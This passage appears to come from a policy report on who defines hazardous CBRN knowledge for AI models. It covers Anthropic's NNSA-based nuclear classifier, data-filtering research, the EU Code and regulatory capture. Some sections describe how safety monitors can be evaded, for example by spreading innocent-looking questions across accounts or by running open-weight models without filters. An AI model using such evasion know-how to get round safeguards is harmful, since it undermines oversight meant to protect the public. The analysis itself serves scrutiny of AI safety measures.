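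These ranges also apply to real conversations only if those conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that they often do not, since the artificial prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real conversations often fell into grey areas. It is also unclear from the post whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to refine the classifier. Classifiers usually do better on examples used to refine them.

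More fundamentally, the test measured only how well the classifier agreed with the NNSA's view of what is concerning. If the agency had overlooked a dangerous line of questioning, the indicators, the example prompts and the artificial prompts made from them would probably all have omitted it. The classifier could then score 96% and still miss those questions every time. An independent test would need prompts from weapons specialists who had not worked on the list.

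### False alarms when real cases are rare

Very few people who talk to Claude are trying to build a nuclear weapon, so even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

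The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the rates are illustrative except the share of concerning conversations caught, 94.8%, which comes from Anthropic's test.

| Concerning conversations | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 99% |
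| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,480 | 9,900 | 51% |

Across all of Claude's traffic, the real false-alarm rate is probably well below 1%, because the classifier is unlikely to mistake a conversation about a recipe or a spreadsheet for a nuclear one. The last row is closer to what might happen if Anthropic ran the classifier only on conversations about nuclear subjects, where a larger share could be concerning. But if only one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, the false-alarm rate also has to be about one in 10,000 for at least half of the flags to be right. To demonstrate a rate that low, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 benign conversations through the classifier without a false alarm.

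The classifier raised some false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the tool classified them as harmless discussion of current events.

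A second check like this can reduce false alarms to a manageable number. In the first illustration, if it cleared 99 of every 100 false flags, about 100 would remain alongside up to 95 correct ones, few enough for a small team to read. But the second check could also clear a dangerous conversation. Anthropic published no figures for either kind of mistake in real use, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of its remaining flags are correct.

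Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real problems comes from its own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts. The classifier flagged their prompts. This was a useful check because the red teamers did not know the classifier was running and so could not adapt to it. However, they were not trying to hide what they wanted. An attacker who spread innocent-looking questions over several accounts would be much harder to detect, and Anthropic did not report catching one.

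### What the NNSA decided and what Anthropic decided

The NNSA chose the indicators, supplied the example prompts and checked the labels. Anthropic decided how to build the classifier, where to set the cut-off, which traffic to monitor and how to respond to a flag. The agency's check only loosely limited the cut-off, since any setting that labelled the test prompts correctly would presumably have passed.

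The cut-off determines how the classifier treats borderline conversations. Anthropic could have set it to flag more, and perhaps caught some of the roughly 11 prompts the classifier missed, but this would have risked flagging more people such as nuclear engineering students, whose coursework is the company's own example of what an overcautious system might refuse. Weapons specialists can advise on how dangerous a missed conversation might be, but their expertise does not settle how many students it is worth inconveniencing to catch one more, a decision Anthropic made when it set the cut-off.

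Anthropic also decides which conversations the classifier runs on, and the government's indicators have no effect on the rest. This matters because coverage can have large gaps. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's separate classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap did not involve the nuclear classifier.

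Users know even less about what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. It monitors conversations as part of a system for identifying misuse, so a flag does not necessarily lead to a refusal. A student might get a full answer and never learn that the classifier had flagged the conversation for review. Anthropic's post does not explain when the company would block an answer or close an account, or whether it would tell the government about a user.

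The list itself is not public, so a reactor physicist outside the project cannot point out that an indicator covers ordinary university material.

### Heidy Khlaaf's criticism

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October article for WIRED, Gault (2025) reported objections from Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the passage reproduced on the institute's page of the same title, she calls Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier guards against something that could not happen.

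She applied the same reasoning to the NNSA's tests. If the testers questioned a model that had not learned sensitive nuclear material, its weak answers would show only that it lacked the data, not that the questions had been thorough. She therefore considered the results a poor basis for a list of risk indicators. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, consists of building systems before a risk arrives.

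Khlaaf is right that a failed attempt to get secrets out of a model reveals little about how a more capable model would behave. But the quality of the list may not depend much on Claude's answers. Anthropic described the indicators as "informed by" the red teaming, and the NNSA could also draw on decades of experience with weapons and with people who seek them. A classifier that screens users' questions can flag someone trying to develop a weapon even if the model can't give them useful information.

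Her argument also assumes that the danger comes from secret information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government classified his work. A model trained on the open internet has far more public information to combine than Phillips had.

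Such a combination might not help much, because a design on paper is still a long way from a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that the nuclear field, unlike biology and cyber security, has physical barriers and mature security that substantially reduce AI's risks to materials and facilities. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in how serious these risks appear, but its point about materials is hard to dispute, since a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. This supports part of Khlaaf's scepticism, though it also suggests that the classifier may be more useful for noticing a well-funded group or a state programme than for stopping a lone amateur.

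The public evidence does not show how much current models could contribute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports better mathematical and scientific reasoning than in earlier models. It describes detailed tests of the models on chemical and biological weapons but has no section on nuclear weapons. If the NNSA has tested these models, the results are probably classified.

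Khlaaf also questioned whether AI companies, which are private, largely unregulated and want more training data, should have access to extremely sensitive national security information. The classifier project seems to have been fairly careful about this. The NNSA kept its classified information to itself, released a list it had written for sharing, and received artificial prompts in return.

Her concern applies more to the wider relationship between Anthropic and the Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA. In late 2025 the company announced a multi-year partnership under the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic wrote that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, and it listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department. None of this shows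 that Anthropic has trained a model on secret data, but the company received the indicators and was also seeking a much larger role in the department's work.

### Whether other developers have adopted the method

Anthropic said in its public announcement that it hoped the project would become "a blueprint that any AI developer can use". It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool.

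The Forum has since set up a group on AI and nuclear security. Its January 2026 update drew on discussions with nuclear security specialists and was meant to lay "a foundation for future collaboration" between them and AI developers, which suggests joint work was still at an early stage. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the NNSA's indicators or a classifier based on them. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies publish few details of their filters and might not want attackers to know about this one.

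Anthropic described a safeguard that others could build "in partnership with NNSA", so a second company copying the method would also probably need the agency's agreement, and some of its specialists' time, to get the indicators and have its labels checked. A foreign developer might find these difficult to get. The method also doesn't work for open-weight models, because people can run them without the developer's classifier.

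### The partnership in 2026

Anthropic's relationship with the government broke down in February 2026. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded use for all lawful purposes. President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk".

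The order covered the Energy Department's nuclear work. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab with nearly 10,000 employees. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department does not appear to have announced the outcome of that review, so it is unclear whether the NNSA still works with Anthropic on the classifier.

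Anthropic could have kept the classifier running under the order, because it already had the indicators and runs the classifier on its own traffic. But red teaming requires NNSA staff to use Claude, which the order's wording prohibited. If that work stopped, Anthropic could keep applying the 2025 list to newer models, but the NNSA would be unable to find out whether those models had made the list outdated. A developer that relies on a government agency for part of its definition of hazardous knowledge can lose access to the agency's expertise because of an unrelated dispute.

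Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In June, an official disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during testing. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the administration ordered Anthropic the same month to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had then allowed the models to return. That decision concerned who could use the models and did not restore the NNSA's role.

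A June executive order also set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, which might give nuclear specialists another way to test Claude. The White House completed the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it covers nuclear weapons or gives the NNSA a role.

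Anthropic has also changed its own policies since September 2023, when it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the weapons thresholds in the September 2026 system card cover only chemistry and biology. Nuclear and radiological threats are still covered in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to meet California's requirements and also uses for the EU Code.

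## Whether public definitions change what companies restrict

Anthropic published a policy on models that could help someone build a biological weapon almost two years before the EU finished its Code of Practice. If the company can follow the Code without changing what it does, the EU has only made a private judgment official, which is what critics mean by relabelling. A company could then tell a virologist that its model refused her request because of European rules, although it would have refused without them.

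Three questions can test whether a public definition merely relabels what a company already restricts: who wrote the definition first, how much the company still decides for itself, and whether its models would withhold different things if the public body had never acted. The last question matters most, because a government can copy a company's rule word for word and still change the company's behaviour by making the rule hard to drop. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe how companies would have behaved without the Code, the testing institutes or the NNSA. The evidence is circumstantial and consists of dates, the reasons companies give for their changes, and differences between companies' practices.

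### Who wrote the thresholds first

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, listed helping people create CBRN threats as an example of misuse. It required stronger protections once access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The company meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It measured the increase against search engines and textbooks but not against other companies' language models, because each company could otherwise excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's.

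OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and was more detailed. It covered all four CBRN fields and graded models from low to critical. A model could reach the high level by enabling anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

The third company was Google, whose DeepMind lab published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024. The framework set "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model might pose severe risks. Its weapons thresholds covered only biology until February 2025, when the company widened them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

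All three companies therefore had published thresholds before the first draft of the EU Code appeared in November 2024. That draft listed CBRN among six types of systemic risk. The drafters later took large-scale discrimination and automated AI research off the main list, but CBRN stayed on it.

The companies had already borrowed from governments when, as these dates suggest, the EU copied the companies. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, the White House obtained voluntary commitments that described how models might lower the barriers to building weapons. Anthropic noted that its safeguards overlapped with those commitments, and OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting them. Anthropic also credited "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, and loosely modelled its safety levels on the American government's biosafety levels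 for laboratories. OpenAI used the most dangerous class in a US public health agency's ranking of biological agents as a benchmark for its critical level.

Anthropic's other main influence was ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such policies to the group's work in 2023 and counts twelve developers that have published one.

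Governments have a good claim to have defined the category first, but the companies and METR were the first to set thresholds for AI models. The entry in the EU's Code of Practice is vaguer than the private texts that came before it. OpenAI's 2023 wording specified how much training the person being helped would have, while the Code requires each signatory to work that out.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at the overlap more systematically in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for descriptions of similar measures. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They offered this as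 evidence of precedent and did not judge whether any company would comply.

The study supports the view that much of the Code restates existing practice, but a matching passage shows only that a company wrote something down. It also doesn't show whether the Code influenced the company or the company influenced the Code. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both revised their frameworks in early 2025, while companies were commenting on drafts of the Code, so companies may have taken some ideas from the drafts. Because the measures mostly concern procedures, two companies could match all of them and still disagree about whether a model should explain the influenza review.

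### Where the items in published filters came from

Companies have the most freedom in choosing individual items to restrict, and they reveal little about how they choose. Fortune (2025) quoted Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, on whether AI companies filter their training data: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Three published projects give a better view of how people choose the items, and all three depend on the same set of test questions.

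*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced those questions, which cover biology, chemistry and cyber security. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI led the project. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 of them.

The writers started from scenarios in which a model helps an attacker, then wrote questions about knowledge close to what the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether the question was too sensitive to publish, and the group withheld 122 biology questions. It also took legal advice on American export controls, so public law affected the set of questions mainly by keeping controlled information out.

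Some of the choices were as much value judgments as scientific ones. Viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, are important in gene therapy. Li and colleagues included questions about them partly because they thought wide public access to this information "is unlikely to provide significant value and could be actively harmful". A patient reading about a gene therapy trial might find the information valuable.

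Li and colleagues then used the questions to test an unlearning method, with the biology papers behind the questions as the forget set. On a small model, the method cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

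*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed CBRN material from training data and trained new models on the rest. Anthropic's definition of this material was a "constitution", a set of written rules that a small language model learned to apply from labelled examples. One of the researchers, Anjali Gopal, had helped lead the WMDP project while at MIT and SecureBio.

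The researchers had no labelled documents for checking their classifiers, so they generated some. For the harmful examples, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answer WMDP questions. They then used WMDP again to test the finished filter. The filter could therefore look successful by removing what the WMDP writers considered hazardous, even if it missed other hazardous material. WMDP also has no nuclear or radiological questions, so the experiment did not measure the filter's effect on that half of the CBRN category.

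Chen and colleagues found that giving a large model the written rules and asking it to apply them worked best on the artificial documents. But when they added this step to the real filter, the filtered model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to specify in simple instructions. If so, a clearly worded public rule might still be a poor guide for a filter unless officials also supplied labelled examples.

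*Deep Ignorance* drew more directly on WMDP, taking its blocklist from the papers behind the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues reported no loss of unrelated abilities, but their tests could not show all of the damage. They tested ordinary biology with school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues had found that, within biology, virology suffered the greatest loss.

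| Project | Who chose the hazardous items | Training data removed | Hazardous-knowledge score | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small model | Academics and consultants | None, because they used unlearning | 65.5% to 29.3% (biology) | 1.5 points of general knowledge and much introductory virology |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic, with WMDP as the test | Not published | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss at the chosen cut-off |
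| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest rule | A language model, from WMDP's biology papers | 8.42% of general documents | 39.7% to 29.9% | About two points of general knowledge, with virology untested |

The scores are not directly comparable because the projects used different models and different selections of questions. Chen and colleagues also chose their cut-off after seeing how various settings traded safety against usefulness. More aggressive settings mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

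*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, lists the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation for seven of its ten authors, so its blocklist might seem to be a public definition. It is more open than any company's filter because the researchers released their code and models. A virologist can find out why the filter would discard a paper and publish an objection.

But making a list openly available does not give it public authority. The British government did not adopt the blocklist, ask developers to use it or invite comments on its terms. The researchers chose biology as a representative example for studying filters, not to decide what the public should be able to learn from a model. A company that copied the blocklist and called it the institute's standard would be misdescribing a research tool.

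Newer filters could leave even more small decisions to developers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, describes removing individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, instead of whole documents. Such a filter might keep the influenza review's conclusions and remove a passage about laboratory methods, but someone would have to decide where that passage began. Anthropic has also warned that some dual-use abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. A better list would not help much in those cases, and the developer would have to decide how much ordinary biology to give up.

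### Company policies since the EU Code

While the EU was settling on all four CBRN fields, OpenAI was narrowing its own list, and Anthropic later did the same. Of those fields, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) closely tracks only biological and chemical weapons, and it moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas that need more research. A model reaches the high threshold if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

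Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The other covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19.

Both companies wrote separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all of CBRN and the other three risks that the Code specifies. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, the company wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its main policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition".

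This looks a lot like relabelling, since each company keeps its own definition for its main policy and writes another document in the regulators' terms. But the law still requires the companies to assess nuclear and radiological risks, which their main frameworks no longer track closely. Neither company appears to have announced a new restriction because of the law.

Google's changes are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind (2025) described a fuller risk assessment in September of that year, two months after the Code appeared. The steps were much the same as in the Code: systematic identification of risks, analysis of a model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities", where the 2024 version referred to powerful ones. The Code may well have prompted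 these changes, but they concern procedure and vocabulary. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new version but found that it still relied on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

Companies imposed some of the most important restrictions under their own thresholds. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the Code was final. That July, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI had filtered biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model and hinted at similar filtering for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, several months before work on the Code began.

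The reasons companies give for later changes also suggest that public definitions had little influence. In its published policy history, Anthropic does not attribute any change in a weapons threshold to a government's definition. The company said it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on a framework from Meta, which later refused to sign the Code. On this evidence, companies seem to learn at least as much from one another as from regulators.

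The Code has not made companies' restrictions alike either. In 2026, a year after the Code appeared, SecureBio still found very large differences in how often models refused the same questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did become much stricter between May and July, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. The timing suggests that Google may have been preparing for enforcement, but it might also have been responding to a new test result, a jailbreak or SecureBio's own questions. Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that did not is less informative because the two groups differ in other ways. Some of the companies that did not sign release open-weight models, for which output filters are much less useful.

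The best reply to the relabelling charge is that a rule copied from industry can still matter if companies are no longer free to abandon it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that a company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It now presents its most ambitious standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to meet alone. Anthropic could make this change because the policy was voluntary. A company that has signed the Code can also revise its framework, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, which can now demand stronger measures and seek fines.

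The Code can also set a minimum for companies that would otherwise do less. A provider of a highly capable model cannot sign the safety chapter and ignore CBRN risks because testing for them is expensive. This minimum is low for now, because a company must set a threshold but can argue for a lenient one. It will rise only if the AI Office rejects some companies' reasoning or uses its contractors' work to set its own thresholds.

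Public definitions also make it easier to see when a company departs from them. Anyone can compare OpenAI's two frameworks and notice that one tracks nuclear weapons less closely than the other. The AI Office can see more, because signatories must report the topics they intend their models to refuse. If a company stopped restricting part of virology, officials could ask why, even if the public never heard about it.

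These are good arguments for the Code, but so far they mostly describe what the AI Office could do. The EU category is still mainly a new name for existing judgments about what models should refuse. However, enforcement began only in August 2026, and a company that had privately tightened its biology filter to satisfy officials would have little reason to announce it.

### The institutes' tests

Testing by the British and American institutes has had a more practical effect, mainly by showing companies where their safeguards fail. When a developer closes a gap the testers found, users can no longer get answers that were available before, even if the company's policy stays the same.

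The companies might have found some of these weaknesses without the institutes. Anthropic, for example, employs its own red teamers and pays outsiders who discover jailbreaks. Government testers probably found others sooner than the companies would have, given how many they reported. How much the institutes helped depends on what the companies' own testers would have missed, and neither group has published a comparison.

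Cases in which a test changed the definition itself are much harder to find. No company appears to have announced that it began restricting a chemical or biological topic because an institute considered it dangerous. Secrecy may partly explain this, since some testing is classified and companies do not publish their detailed lists. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for feedback from the US government when the company decides which capabilities to track, but readers cannot tell which decisions that feedback affected. DualChem, the chemistry test that the American centre helped shape, came out only in late October 2026, so developers have had little time to respond.

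The relabelling charge applies less to the institutes than to the EU, because the institutes have mostly not given companies an official definition to adopt. It applies more when a company advertises government testing as if officials had approved its restrictions. A virologist who is refused an answer and hears that the government tested the model could easily conclude that officials had agreed to the refusal, even if the testers had checked only how well the company enforced its own policy.

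### The nuclear indicators

The case against relabelling is strongest for nuclear weapons. The indicators came from the NNSA, and Anthropic could not lawfully have collected all the knowledge behind them on its own. OpenAI also relies on officials in this field. Under its 2025 framework, if a model could meaningfully help someone obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon, the company will strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors", partly because classified information is difficult to handle.

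Anthropic kept a good deal of discretion over how to use the indicators, so the classifier is a joint product. But Anthropic did not have the list of indicators before, so it could not have been relabeling a list of its own.

The size of the difference is still uncertain, and Anthropic has not published the counts needed to measure it. In 2023 Anthropic was already using a classifier to identify harmful requests, and its policy mentioned CBRN threats, so it might have caught some of the same conversations without the NNSA's help. To measure what the indicators added, Anthropic could run both systems on the same traffic and count the concerning conversations that only the new one flagged, as well as the reactor physicists and students whom only the new one flagged by mistake.

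## Whether companies or security agencies capture the definitions

When officials adopt a definition that companies used first, they may have picked the best one available, or the companies may have steered them towards one that suits the industry. The wording could be the same either way, so anyone who alleges capture needs evidence of how the officials chose the definition. Security agencies and elected politicians also have an interest in the result, and their priorities may not match the public's either.

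### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought that industries with enough political power would prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, which newcomers would share. One of his examples was trucking. In the early 1930s, as trucks took freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

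Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Scholars have nonetheless identified the article with the idea ever since. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but somebody gains from almost any rule. A sensible definition of hazardous biology could benefit both a large AI company and the public.

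Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. A critic should therefore show what the public interest required, in terms others could dispute. The critic should also show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of the shift.

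One case in Moss and Carpenter's book shows why they ask for so much evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies used for broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. The book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, reports that there is essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

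Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of 6. If industry influence reduces that benefit by 3, the public is still better off with the rule, and the capture is weak. If influence reduces it by 8, the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement, and the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

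This definition of capture may be too hard to meet. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* called it "exceptionally demanding" and noted that the editors concede, in a footnote, that probably no case meets it without controversy. The law professor Sidney Shapiro would accept weaker evidence. According to The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), he argued that when an agency frequently adopts rules that favour the companies it regulates, this raises "at least an inference of capture". But his standard requires a series of decisions, and officials have made few binding ones about hazardous knowledge in AI models.

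### Lobbying and shared outlook

Companies can influence officials by asking for particular rules or by shaping how officials see the problem. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners with officials, as an important channel in 13 interviews, and agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15. Some worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation, although Wei and colleagues note that this is not always harmful.

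A shared outlook is harder to detect. In what scholars call cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. Shared backgrounds, personal networks and respect for technical status can contribute. Experts mentioned status in seven of the interviews, but none suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as one scholar said regulators had in finance.

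A shared outlook could distort a definition of hazardous knowledge without any lobbying. If company staff, government testers and outside evaluators all picture the attacker as a novice with a chatbot, they will write tests for novices and may overlook what a trained team could do. They may also give too little weight to virologists whom the models refuse to help, if they all come from security backgrounds. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would probably miss such cases, because it requires the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest.

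In early 2024, most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Their view predates the EU Code, the nuclear classifier and the reorganisation of the American institute.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one way companies might capture regulators, which is by giving them more technical information than anyone else does. The study examined 2,664 public comments sent to American federal agencies about 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to control what regulators know. But much of the exchange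 about chemical and biological risks happens in private testing, which produces no public comments.

### Which way a company would push

A narrow definition saves a company money because the company can run fewer tests and maintain fewer filters, and it loses fewer customers to refusals. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Moss and Carpenter think that companies now press for less regulation more often than for more. OpenAI and Anthropic both narrowed the weapons thresholds in their main policies to chemistry and biology. This fits the incentive to save money, but each company may have judged the nuclear and radiological risks to be smaller or better handled elsewhere. Changing a company's own policy is also different from lobbying to change a public one.

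A demanding definition, however, can hurt rivals, as the weight limits hurt truckers. Suppose a rule required every developer to block detailed laboratory virology. A company that runs its model on its own servers could add an output filter. A developer of open-weight models could not rely on a filter, and would have to remove the knowledge from the model or stop releasing the model. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to meet the same standard.

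The evidence that AI companies capture these definitions is thin. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that has weakened considerably since early 2024. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, but that argument is less persuasive for developers with much smaller budgets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also notes that large companies have often used existing rules to their advantage. A company could do the same with a public hazard definition it had not asked for.

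An official definition may also reduce the blame a developer faces. If someone used its model in an attack, the developer could reply that it had restricted everything the government considered dangerous. Regulation has long held this attraction for companies. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss warn against treating this much-quoted letter as proof of capture, since it shows only what Olney expected.

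There is no equivalent letter from an AI company. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A company might make that request because it wanted official cover, tests its rivals would struggle with, or simply competent testers.

A definition set at the level of the largest companies' existing practice would serve all these interests, because it would require little change from those companies, force others to catch up and be issued in the government's name. The CBRN entry in the EU Code comes fairly close to this, because the leading companies were already assessing such risks when the drafters wrote it. But drafters with nine months to produce a workable text would also have had good reason to start from existing practice.

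### Companies' access to the drafting of the EU Code

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting based on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings they submitted questions in advance through an online platform, voted on one another's questions and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only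 minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for providers, unless the spokesperson meant only the channels open to everyone. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

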